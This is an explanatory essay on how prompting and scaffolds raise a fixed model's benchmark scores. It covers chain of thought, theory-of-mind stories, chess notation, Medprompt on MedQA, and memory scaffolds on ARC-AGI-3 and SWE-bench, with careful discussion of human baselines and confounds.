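These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. He and colleagues prove limits that apply to any transformer, however it was trained. If someone replaces the chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, accuracy can't exceed what a fixed-depth circuit could achieve, which on some problems is no better than guessing. One such problem is multiplying a long series of elements from a mathematical group called A₅, which amounts to tracking repeated reshuffles of five objects.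 He and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems. The models solved every length tested with a chain of thought, but fell to chance when the chain was erased.

These limits concern inputs that keep getting longer, so a model with many layers may solve a short problem in one pass through them. Experiments on larger models suggest the steps matter in practice too. In tests by He and colleagues, erasing the chains of thought of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. But developers had trained those models to work through a chain, so the drop probably overstates how much a prompt would help a model without that training.

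### Where chain of thought does not help

If chain of thought helps by letting the model calculate step by step, it should help little on questions that need little calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks about manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it.

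"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Chain of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on grade-school mathematics, but little or not at all on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Even the small gains elsewhere may overstate the benefit, because chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer and most studies don't give the direct method an equivalent budget.

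The BIG-Bench Hard scores fit this account. Chain of thought raised text-davinci-003's score by 30 points on the tasks Suzgun and colleagues classed as algorithmic and by 7 points on the language tasks. It lowered the score on five tasks, including Movie Recommendation, where the model was already well ahead of the average human rater.

Prompting a model to work step by step helps little on some reasoning problems because the hard part is finding the rule, which comes before there are any steps to carry out. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, gave models a few examples of a hidden rule and asked them to apply it to a new case. GPT-4 solved 11.9% of a text version of the ARC grid puzzles, and prompting techniques that had worked on other tasks gave no significant help. Later models do far better on puzzles of this kind, so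 the result only shows the limits of prompting for 2023 models.

If a chain-of-thought prompt doesn't improve a model's performance, that is therefore evidence against hidden ability in arithmetic or logic, but much weaker evidence against it in common sense or taste. Testing for hidden ability in those areas takes a different kind of prompt, as with the persona that made GPT-4.5 convincing in the Turing test. Asking for chain of thought also adds less with reasoning models, because they write out their steps without being asked.

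### Theory-of-mind questions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested it with 16 very short stories. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister then borrows the shoes and puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah, getting ready later, assumes the shoes are under her dress.

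GPT-4 answered about 79% of the questions correctly with a plain prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised this by about 10 points, and combining that phrase with two worked examples raised it to 100%. The human score was 87%, plus or minus 4 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose by 41 points to 91%, largely because prompting got it to commit to an answer. With a plain prompt, it had often said that the story did not contain enough information.

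The gain is convincing evidence that the prompt elicited an ability GPT-4 already had. Its accuracy on the stories it had failed also improved when the worked examples were about photographs and maps instead of people's beliefs, so those examples can't have taught it to reason about beliefs.

The evidence for the crossing is much weaker. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey got 320 answers per prompt by running only 16 questions 20 times each, and GPT-4's errors were concentrated in four of those questions. The 125 human participants had 18 seconds to read each story before a yes-or-no question replaced it. GPT-4 could see the story throughout and could write a short explanation. The researchers marked these explanations by hand and accepted some that gave the right reasoning as one of several possibilities. They wrote that a direct numerical comparison between people and models "is not warranted",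 although they put the two scores side by side in their abstract. The study shows that a prompt can remove nearly all of a model's errors on these stories, but it is unknown whether the model then understood them better than an attentive reader.

### Chess

A prompt can work without any reasoning steps, as one did in chess. OpenAI's chat models had played badly, but in September 2023 the programmer Grant Slatton reported that the company's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play at roughly 1,800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. Slatton gave the model each game as a list of moves in Portable Game Notation, the standard text format for recording chess, and let it continue the list. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, later estimated its rating at about 1,750 from games against chess engines, though it sometimes made illegal moves.

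This comparison does not hold the model fixed, because the chat models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct have different weights. The ratings are also only a rough human baseline, since they came mainly from games against programs.

In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight ran a cleaner experiment, changing the prompt but keeping the same chat model, GPT-4o. The model played considerably better when the prompt included three short examples of a game and the next move. It also improved when told to repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Repeating the moves turns a question in a chat into something much closer to an ordinary game record, without adding any analysis of the position.

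Dynomight's explanation is that OpenAI's models learn chess from game records in pretraining, and that the chat format then makes the skill hard to reach. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) lends this some support, reporting that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in Portable Game Notation, restricted to players rated 1,800 or higher. The explanation is incomplete, because even the best prompts did not raise GPT-4o to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how the two models' training differed.

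## Worked case: GPT-4 and medical licensing questions

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it answered about 80% of a standard set of medical licensing questions correctly with simple prompts. In November, researchers at Microsoft raised its score above 90% with a procedure called Medprompt, which changes none of the model's weights. That put GPT-4 ahead of Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine. Several teams had tested models on the same questions since 2022, so we can check which human baseline each model crossed and how much prompting contributed.

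### The questions and their human baselines

The questions come from MedQA, a collection in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Doctors must pass this three-step exam to practise in the US. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The usual test has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. MedQA also has about 10,000 training questions, which both Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 use.

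Candidates need roughly 60% to pass the official exam, although the threshold varies from year to year. This figure is only approximate for MedQA, which is unofficial and mixes questions from the exam's three steps. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) also gives an "expert score" of 87%. The paper uses the same score for the licensing questions in MMLU, which proved much easier in its own tests, so 87% is better treated as a rough reference than as a measured score for doctors on MedQA.

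### From the pass mark to Med-PaLM 2

| Date | Model | Prompting | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | InstructGPT | Question only | 46.0% |
| December 2022 | Codex | Five worked examples | 56.2% |
| December 2022 | Codex | Same, with a vote over 100 answers | 60.2% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Five examples | 60.3% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Chain of thought, with a vote over 11 answers | 67.6% |
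| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Question only | 78.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Five examples | 81.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Five examples | 79.7% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Two-stage prompting, 44 answers | 85.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, tuned only on MedQA | Best reported | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Medprompt | 90.2% |

Codex reached the pass mark only when Liévin and colleagues took the most common of its 100 answers to each question. It passed by 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error of about 2.7 points for a test of this length.

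The first clear crossing came in the same month, from Google's Flan-PaLM. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) found that the model was level with the pass mark when given five examples. Adding chain of thought made no difference, but a vote over 11 chains of thought raised the same model's score to 67.6%, clearly past the pass mark.

Med-PaLM, which people often credit with this crossing, scored 67.2% on MedQA, no better than Flan-PaLM, the model it was tuned from. The medical tuning was very light. It left the model's weights frozen and used 40 example answers from clinicians to train only a short string of numbers placed before each prompt. This greatly improved the model's written answers to patients' questions.

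*Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, February 2023) reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the passing threshold on all three steps of the exam. A month later, GPT-4 scored far above that threshold. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) used the simplest prompts they could, and GPT-4 got 84% to 87% on official practice materials. Asking it to think step by step did not help on the official sample exam, which fits the broader finding that chain of thought adds little on questions that need little calculation.

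Google responded by combining a new base model, PaLM 2, with medical fine-tuning and elaborate prompting. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), Med-PaLM 2 wrote 11 chains of thought for each question. It then used all 11 to write an improved answer, repeating this second stage 33 times before a final vote. Even its best version scored just below the 87% line.

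### How Medprompt works

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, built Medprompt from three existing ideas: worked examples, chain of thought and voting. It has a preparation stage, which runs once:

1. GPT-4 answers each training question, writing out its reasoning first.
2. A program compares the answer with the key. It keeps the question and reasoning if the answer is right, and discards both if it is wrong.
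3. A second, smaller model converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

The remaining steps run for every test question:

4. The program converts the test question into a vector and finds the five stored questions whose vectors are closest to it.
5. It builds a prompt from those five questions, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, followed by the test question.
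6. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a new random order each time.
7. The most common answer wins.

One training question describes a 22-year-old marathon runner with pain in the right ribs and asks which muscle would help correct the movement of two of the ribs. According to GPT-4's reasoning, the main muscle involved is not among the options, and the answer is the pectoralis minor, which attaches to the third, fourth and fifth ribs. That answer is correct, so the question and GPT-4's reasoning can go into the store.

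Another MedQA question illustrates the answering stage, though the retrieved examples and votes are invented. A 65-year-old man has stiff limbs, a tremor at rest and a shuffling walk, and an antiviral drug relieves his symptoms. The options are amantadine, ribavirin, aciclovir and levodopa. The program might retrieve five questions about movement disorders and put them in the prompt. Suppose GPT-4 then picks amantadine four times and levodopa once. Levodopa is a plausible wrong answer because it treats Parkinson's disease, but it is not an antiviral. The program counts votes by drug, since a drug's letter can change between rounds, and returns amantadine.

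Shuffling matters because models can favour an answer position regardless of its content. When Liévin and colleagues tested InstructGPT with a direct prompt, it chose option D 414 times, although D was correct for only 265 questions. GPT-4's bias is milder. Changing the order of the options each time stops a preference for D from adding votes to the same wrong answer.

Checking only the final answer can let through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but evidence from InstructGPT suggests that the check still removes most bad reasoning. A medical expert on Liévin's team read 50 of that model's chains of thought and found a reasoning error in 2 of the 16 that reached the right answer and in 29 of the 34 that reached a wrong one.

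### What each part adds

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives GPT-4's MedQA score as the researchers added each component.

| Prompt | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Examples include GPT-4's own reasoning | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Similar examples replace random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Vote over five shuffled answers | 90.2% | 1.8 |

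The gains are only approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The paper's text also gives the vote's gain as 2.2 points, which does not match these scores. More puzzlingly, the first two scores are about 2.5 points higher than the March scores for the same kinds of prompt, and neither paper explains why. Medprompt added 8.8 points to the March score with five examples, but only 6.3 to the November one.

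GPT-4 scored 0.3 points above the 87% line once its examples included its own reasoning, but a lead that small could easily be chance. Only the full procedure put it ahead by more than the margin of error, about 1.6 points at that level. A larger version of the procedure, with 20 examples and 11 votes, reached 90.6%.

Explanations written by GPT-4 also worked better as prompt examples than explanations written by experts. With the same five examples for every question and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% using explanations that Google's team had written for Med-PaLM 2 and 86.9% using its own. The expert explanations did no better than random examples with no explanation. Nori and colleagues note that GPT-4's explanations were longer and broke the reasoning into smaller steps, and suggest that they may suit the model better. This is good evidence of elicitation, since GPT-4 supplied the medical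 content of the explanations and the researchers used the answer key only to filter them.

Medprompt also needs fewer model calls than Med-PaLM 2's two-stage method, at five per question instead of 44. The five calls exclude preparation, which takes at least one call per training question, or about eight more per test question if those calls are spread over this test alone. The total is still well below 44, and new test questions don't require repeating the preparation.

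Researchers who try many prompts on the same questions may end up with one that suits those questions by luck. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each of nine medical datasets and did not look at those questions until they had finished designing the prompt. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest. Medprompt also raised GPT-4's scores on eight other tests, in subjects such as law, accounting, engineering and nursing, by an average of 7.3 points over a prompt with no examples, compared with 7.1 points on the medical datasets. These results make it unlikely that the researchers had tuned the procedure too closely to MedQA, though they can't rule out that GPT-4 saw the questions in training.

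### Did a generalist beat a specialist?

GPT-4 with Medprompt outperformed Med-PaLM 2 on the published scores. Its 3.7-point lead on MedQA is larger than chance would explain. It also scored higher on seven of the other eight datasets, though on one of them by only 0.2 points, and tied on the eighth. The comparison favours Med-PaLM 2 in one respect, because its figures are its best across several prompting methods, while GPT-4 used Medprompt throughout.

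The result does not show that medical training is useless, because the two systems also had different base models. An early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, scored 86.1% on MedQA with five simple examples in the prompt, almost exactly Med-PaLM 2's best score. Measuring the value of medical fine-tuning would require testing the same base model with and without it, using the same prompts. Nori and colleagues instead took Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google's publications.

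Med-PaLM 2 relied on both prompting and fine-tuning, so comparing it with GPT-4 does not test one method against the other. When each model was given five plain examples, GPT-4 led by 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Prompting then added 5.7 points to the main version of Med-PaLM 2 and 8.8 to GPT-4. Part of GPT-4's final lead may therefore come from Medprompt being the better prompting method, and Med-PaLM 2 might have gained from it too.

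GPT-4 also had help from specialist data. Google used MedQA's training questions to adjust its model's weights, and Microsoft used them to check GPT-4's reasoning and fill its prompts. Choosing similar questions instead of random ones added only about a point, so Medprompt does not work mainly by finding near-copies of the test questions. But it still needs a large set of relevant questions with reliable answers, which many users won't have.

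The hardest objection to settle is that GPT-4's undisclosed training data could include medical textbooks or MedQA itself. At Google, Singhal and colleagues searched the text used to train PaLM 2 and found long overlapping passages for only 12 of the 1,273 test questions, but outsiders cannot run that search for GPT-4. In March, Nori and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 reproduce official exam questions and never got even a 50% match, although it sometimes reproduced questions from a popular reading test almost word for word. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 had not trained on the exam questions. Its high scores on official practice questions behind a paywall are better evidence that memorised questions do not explain its performance with simple prompts. The researchers did not report Medprompt scores on those questions.

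The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline, namely that a general model with good prompts and access to the benchmark's training questions beat the best published medical system on multiple-choice questions.

### What the questions measure

None of these studies gave MedQA to doctors. In more recent studies, people scored well below 87% on similar questions. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* (2025), users of a commercial question bank averaged 64% on 40 USMLE-style social science questions. GPT-4 scored 75%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 39 of the 40 right. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (2026), four gastroenterologists averaged 51%, with scores from 38% to 69%, while the best model scored 84%. Four doctors are too few for a firm baseline, as the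 study acknowledges.

GPT-4 had probably passed the average candidate by March 2023 with a plain prompt. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 scored about 85% on the German licensing exam, between the 92nd and 99th percentile of candidates. Medprompt's crossing depends on using a much higher baseline of 87%.

High scores are also weaker evidence of clinical ability than they seem. "Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing" describes licensing exams as mainly tests of recalling and applying accumulated knowledge, where a model trained on vast amounts of text has its greatest advantage. Yet "Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?" (2026) observes that people often take success on MedQA as a sign that a model does more than match patterns.

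GPT-4's scores depend partly on the format of the questions. The March tests of GPT-4 included official questions that referred to a photograph or chart, but the model received only the text. It still answered 70% to 80% of them correctly. For one patient with heartburn, it ignored the missing photograph and chose the most common cause. That is sensible reasoning, but a correct answer reached this way doesn't prove the model could have interpreted the image. Adding a fifth option to the MedQA questions lowered GPT-4's score by about three points when the prompt included examples and about four when it didn't.

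*Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (2025) removed the answer options from ten official sample questions and asked four free chatbots to name the diagnosis. This task is more realistic, because patients do not come with answer options, but ten questions are too few for a reliable score. Even without options, such questions supply all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's interactive diagnosis test includes those decisions.

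Singhal and colleagues compared Med-PaLM 2 with doctors on written answers to 1,066 questions from the public. The doctors had no time limit and could use reference materials. Other doctors, who did not know the source of each answer, preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, including reasoning and likelihood of harm. They preferred the human answers on the ninth, inaccurate or irrelevant content. The model's answers were much longer, which may have influenced the ratings. The study is more relevant to giving medical advice than a multiple-choice score is, but it did not involve treating patients.

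Models have since come close to the maximum on licensing questions. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, prompted without worked examples, beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on MedQA. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese licensing exam, so even a much better prompt could add only a few points.

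## Measuring what a scaffold adds to a fixed model

Medprompt was already a small scaffold, since a program around GPT-4 retrieved the examples and counted the votes. On tasks that take hundreds of steps, the surrounding program also determines what information the model receives from earlier steps, which can change a score by tens of points. Researchers measure this effect by running one fixed model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games became the main example in 2026.

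### The games and their three sets

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes a move, and nothing changes until the player acts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition.

Scores from different sets are not interchangeable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the private games as much harder than the public ones for both people and AI. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. In the official test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report better.

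### How a scaffold makes a model forget

A language model keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next. On every turn, the scaffold has to send it a record of the game so far. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold does this in four steps:

1. It sends the model the record and the latest frame.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a short visible reply that includes its next move.
3. The scaffold adds the reply and the resulting frame to the record, but discards the private reasoning.
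4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold deletes the oldest turns.

A model may work out on one turn that a certain block opens a door, then have to work it out again on the next, because it can see its recent moves but not the thinking behind them. It soon loses the moves too, because the frames take up so much text. In similar experiments that summarised old turns instead of deleting them, *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) found that the record filled up about once every six moves.

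A scaffold can preserve more in several ways. It can send the private reasoning back with each new request, or replace old turns with a summary the model writes, which developers call compaction. It can also invite the model to put notes in its visible replies, as the Standard scaffold does. With that scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour.

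Code tools do more, because a program can both store the rules and apply them. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, one of the model's programs for a maze game compared its predictions with what happened, and a wrong prediction reveals a mistaken rule.

### The same model in different scaffolds

OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol's record retained its reasoning and summarised old turns instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Neither setting contains any information about the games. OpenAI reported only their combined effect, so we cannot tell from its result which one mattered more. The new score is still below the average tester's estimated 48%, so it does not count as a crossing.

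A more elaborate scaffold did take GPT-5.6 Sol past the average tester on the same public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% with Schema. Second attempts may account for some of that score, because Schema replayed any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The researchers also measured the score themselves, on games that anyone designing a scaffold could study in advance.

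Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) then made the most dramatic claim, a score of 100% on the public games with the same model inside AVO, a scaffold it had built to speed up software on graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory of earlier attempts, results and reasoning. A supervisor watches for repeated, fruitless attempts and can steer the model towards another approach.

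NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference between 30% and 100% to AVO, because the two tests used different reasoning settings and evaluation setups. The games also differed, since official scores come from the semi-private set. The subtitle of NVIDIA's announcement nonetheless presents the result as AVO raising the model from 30% to 100%. The result does show that Opus 5, with enough support, can complete all 183 public levels about as efficiently as the median person who finished them.

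*VISTA* (2026) also reports a perfect score on the public games, with a scaffold that shows the model images and lets it look back at any earlier frame in full detail. AVO gave Opus 5 only text, but both scaffolds keep a lasting record of the game, so memory is a likely cause of both results. NVIDIA did not isolate the effect of AVO's memory, but as Lencevicius points out, the VISTA team added components to the official scaffold one at a time, including summaries in place of deletion and files for notes.

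ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra is a much better comparison, because the model and the semi-private games stayed the same. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter scaffold uses the memory features that each developer designed for its own models, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

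| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.9 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard scaffold. With the Adapter, it did better with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold. The Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so higher spending cannot explain the gain.

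Oddly, the model's score in the Standard column was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. At the no-effort setting, it may have done more of its reasoning in the visible replies, which the scaffold keeps. The gap could also be due to chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

GPT-6 Astra missed the official human baseline in the Standard scaffold but crossed it in the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels.

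The new model also raised the score, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra when both used the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with the Provider Adapter.

Later models show the same pattern to different degrees. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard scaffold and 100% with the Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7%. The same list gives Gemini 4 Argon's Provider Adapter score, so it probably shows each model's better score, which would make the gap for Fable 5.2 16.5 points.

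### Splitting the gap into parts

To find out which part of the Provider Adapter makes the difference, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four scaffolds, changing one component at a time. "Notes" in the table means the instructions invite the model to write down anything it may need later.

| Game | Standard: deletion, notes | Summaries, notes | Summaries only | Provider Adapter: summaries, retained reasoning |
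|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 | 18.1 | 100 | 18.1 | 100 |
| sb26 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| r11l | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| cd82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The total gap is 62.6 points. Replacing deletion with summaries added 53.8 points, or 86% of the gap. Lencevicius also had to remove the invitation to take notes, because the Provider Adapter does not include one. Removing it lowered the score by 26.8 points, and adding retained reasoning raised it by 35.5. Because of that loss, the two gains add up to more than 100% of the gap. Summaries with notes came within 9 points of the Provider Adapter without retained reasoning, so written notes may provide much of the benefit of retained reasoning, but Lencevicius did not test a scaffold with both.

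The exact shares are uncertain because each number in the table comes from a single counted run of one model, and two runs of ft09 in the Standard scaffold scored 58.2 and 18.1. With summaries only, a run of ft09 scored 71.4 before ending in an error, and Lencevicius replaced it with one that scored 18.1. Counting the earlier run instead reduces the share for retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. He had also chosen games where the Provider Adapter was known to help a lot. The experiment is reasonable evidence that forgetting caused most of the gap on these four games, but weak evidence about the exact contribution of each remedy or about the other games.

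Better memory was not enough for Gemini 3.8 Flash to finish the game r11l, where it cleared at most two of the six levels with any of the four scaffolds. Either the model could not work out the next level, or it needed a kind of help that none of these scaffolds provided.

If memory is the problem, it should matter more as a game goes on. In ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games, the Standard scaffold cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached, but only 15 of the 26 it reached from the fourth level onwards. The Provider Adapter cleared 47 of 50 in the early group and 63 of 75 in the later one. These results are consistent with memory being the problem but don't prove it, because a run ends at the first level it fails, so the figures mostly reflect where each run stopped.

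### Did the official test hide ability or withhold help?

OpenAI argues that the Standard scaffold understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A test that removes the reasoning after every move therefore measures the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. In *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, *The Decoder* also questioned whether the comparison between companies was fair, because ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already offered. The article's headline comparison is itself flawed because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is a public score and Opus 5's 30.2% is not.

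ARC Prize supports the Standard scaffold, arguing that it treats every model alike. The scaffold gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it choose what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who build scaffolds for it.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that gains from specially built scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. This example is less clear evidence for that, because tr87 was not one of the three target games, so the scaffold seems to have transferred to one new game and failed on another.

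The two sides are closer than the argument suggested. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that scaffolds made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. He accepted general settings that are open to all customers, if the tester reports them and the cost. ARC Prize's current policy follows that distinction. ARC Prize can report a Standard score and a Provider Adapter score for the same model, clearly labelled, and it leaves code tools off unless it states otherwise.

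OpenAI has the better argument about which of these two settings to use when deciding whether a model has crossed the human baseline. Retained reasoning gives a model something like the memory the human testers had, without telling it how to play. The Standard score is still useful because it also measures how well a model copes when it has to keep its own notes. ARC Prize's objection is much stronger against scaffolds such as Schema, whose designers knew what kind of game the model would face.

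### Checking and retrying

Two earlier results relied on a different mechanism, finding errors in an answer and trying again. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, applied it to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a proof and revised it. The same model, given a separate prompt, then checked the proof line by line and listed errors and gaps, which it tried to repair. The program accepted a proof only after it passed the check five times in a row.

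The procedure solved five of the six problems, which at seven points each gave it 35 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. The same model had earned about 32% of the points, too few for a bronze, in an independent evaluation that selected the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Extra computing was not the only cause of the gain, since 32 attempts also use a lot of computing. The checks produced much of the gain, and they did not need an outside grader or answer key. The human contestants, however, had nine hours over two days and nobody to check their work.

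Poetiq, a start-up, used a similar approach on ARC-AGI-2, the set of static grid puzzles that preceded the games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls such systems refinement loops, meaning that they repeatedly improve a solution to one task in response to feedback. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, which provide the feedback. The model can write a program that turns each example's input into its output, run it, check where it fails and revise it.

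Poetiq's system, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on the semi-private puzzles in a test that ARC Prize verified in December 2025, at about $31 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31% at less than a dollar per puzzle. The average human tester scored 60%, which Poetiq's system passed only on the public puzzles, according to the company.

### Coding scaffolds that change little

In 2026, studies of programming often found that changing the scaffold hardly affected the share of tasks solved. The most careful of these, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. It also repeated runs of every model to measure how much scores vary when nothing changes. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The others, Claude Code and OpenCode, add file tools, long instructions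 and automatic summaries.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running one scaffold again. In eight of 12 comparisons on a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could establish that the scaffolds differed by less than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

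Other studies found similar results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent for each of four models, and none raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt. Five of the 12 combinations did significantly worse, one of them by 29 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

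*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found substantial differences between seven scaffolds, and the same one had the best average score with all three models tested. However, some large gaps are caused by a bad connection between the scaffold and the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. They also found a genuine weakness in OpenCode when it was paired with the model Qwen3.8-27B. It trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit the length limit.

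A scaffold also seems to add less to a more capable model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified scores for mini-SWE-agent and the developers' own scaffolds. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% with its developer's scaffold, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 74.2% to 76.2%. The conditions were not identical, and the newer model had less room to improve.

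### When the scaffold matters

Lencevicius ran a second experiment that helps explain why the games and the coding tests gave such different results. He built short artificial tasks in which a model sees a fact early on and later needs it to choose among ten options. The tasks came in two versions, only one of which let the model look the fact up again. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 100% on both versions when it could see the full history. When the scaffold deleted old turns, the model still scored 100% if it could look the fact up, but only 7.5% if it could not, about what guessing would give.

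In programming, a model that forgets earlier work usually loses time but can still succeed, because its files stay on disk and it can rerun failed tests. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model has to infer the rules from events that have already passed. If the scaffold deletes both the record of those events and what the model inferred from them, the model has to start over.

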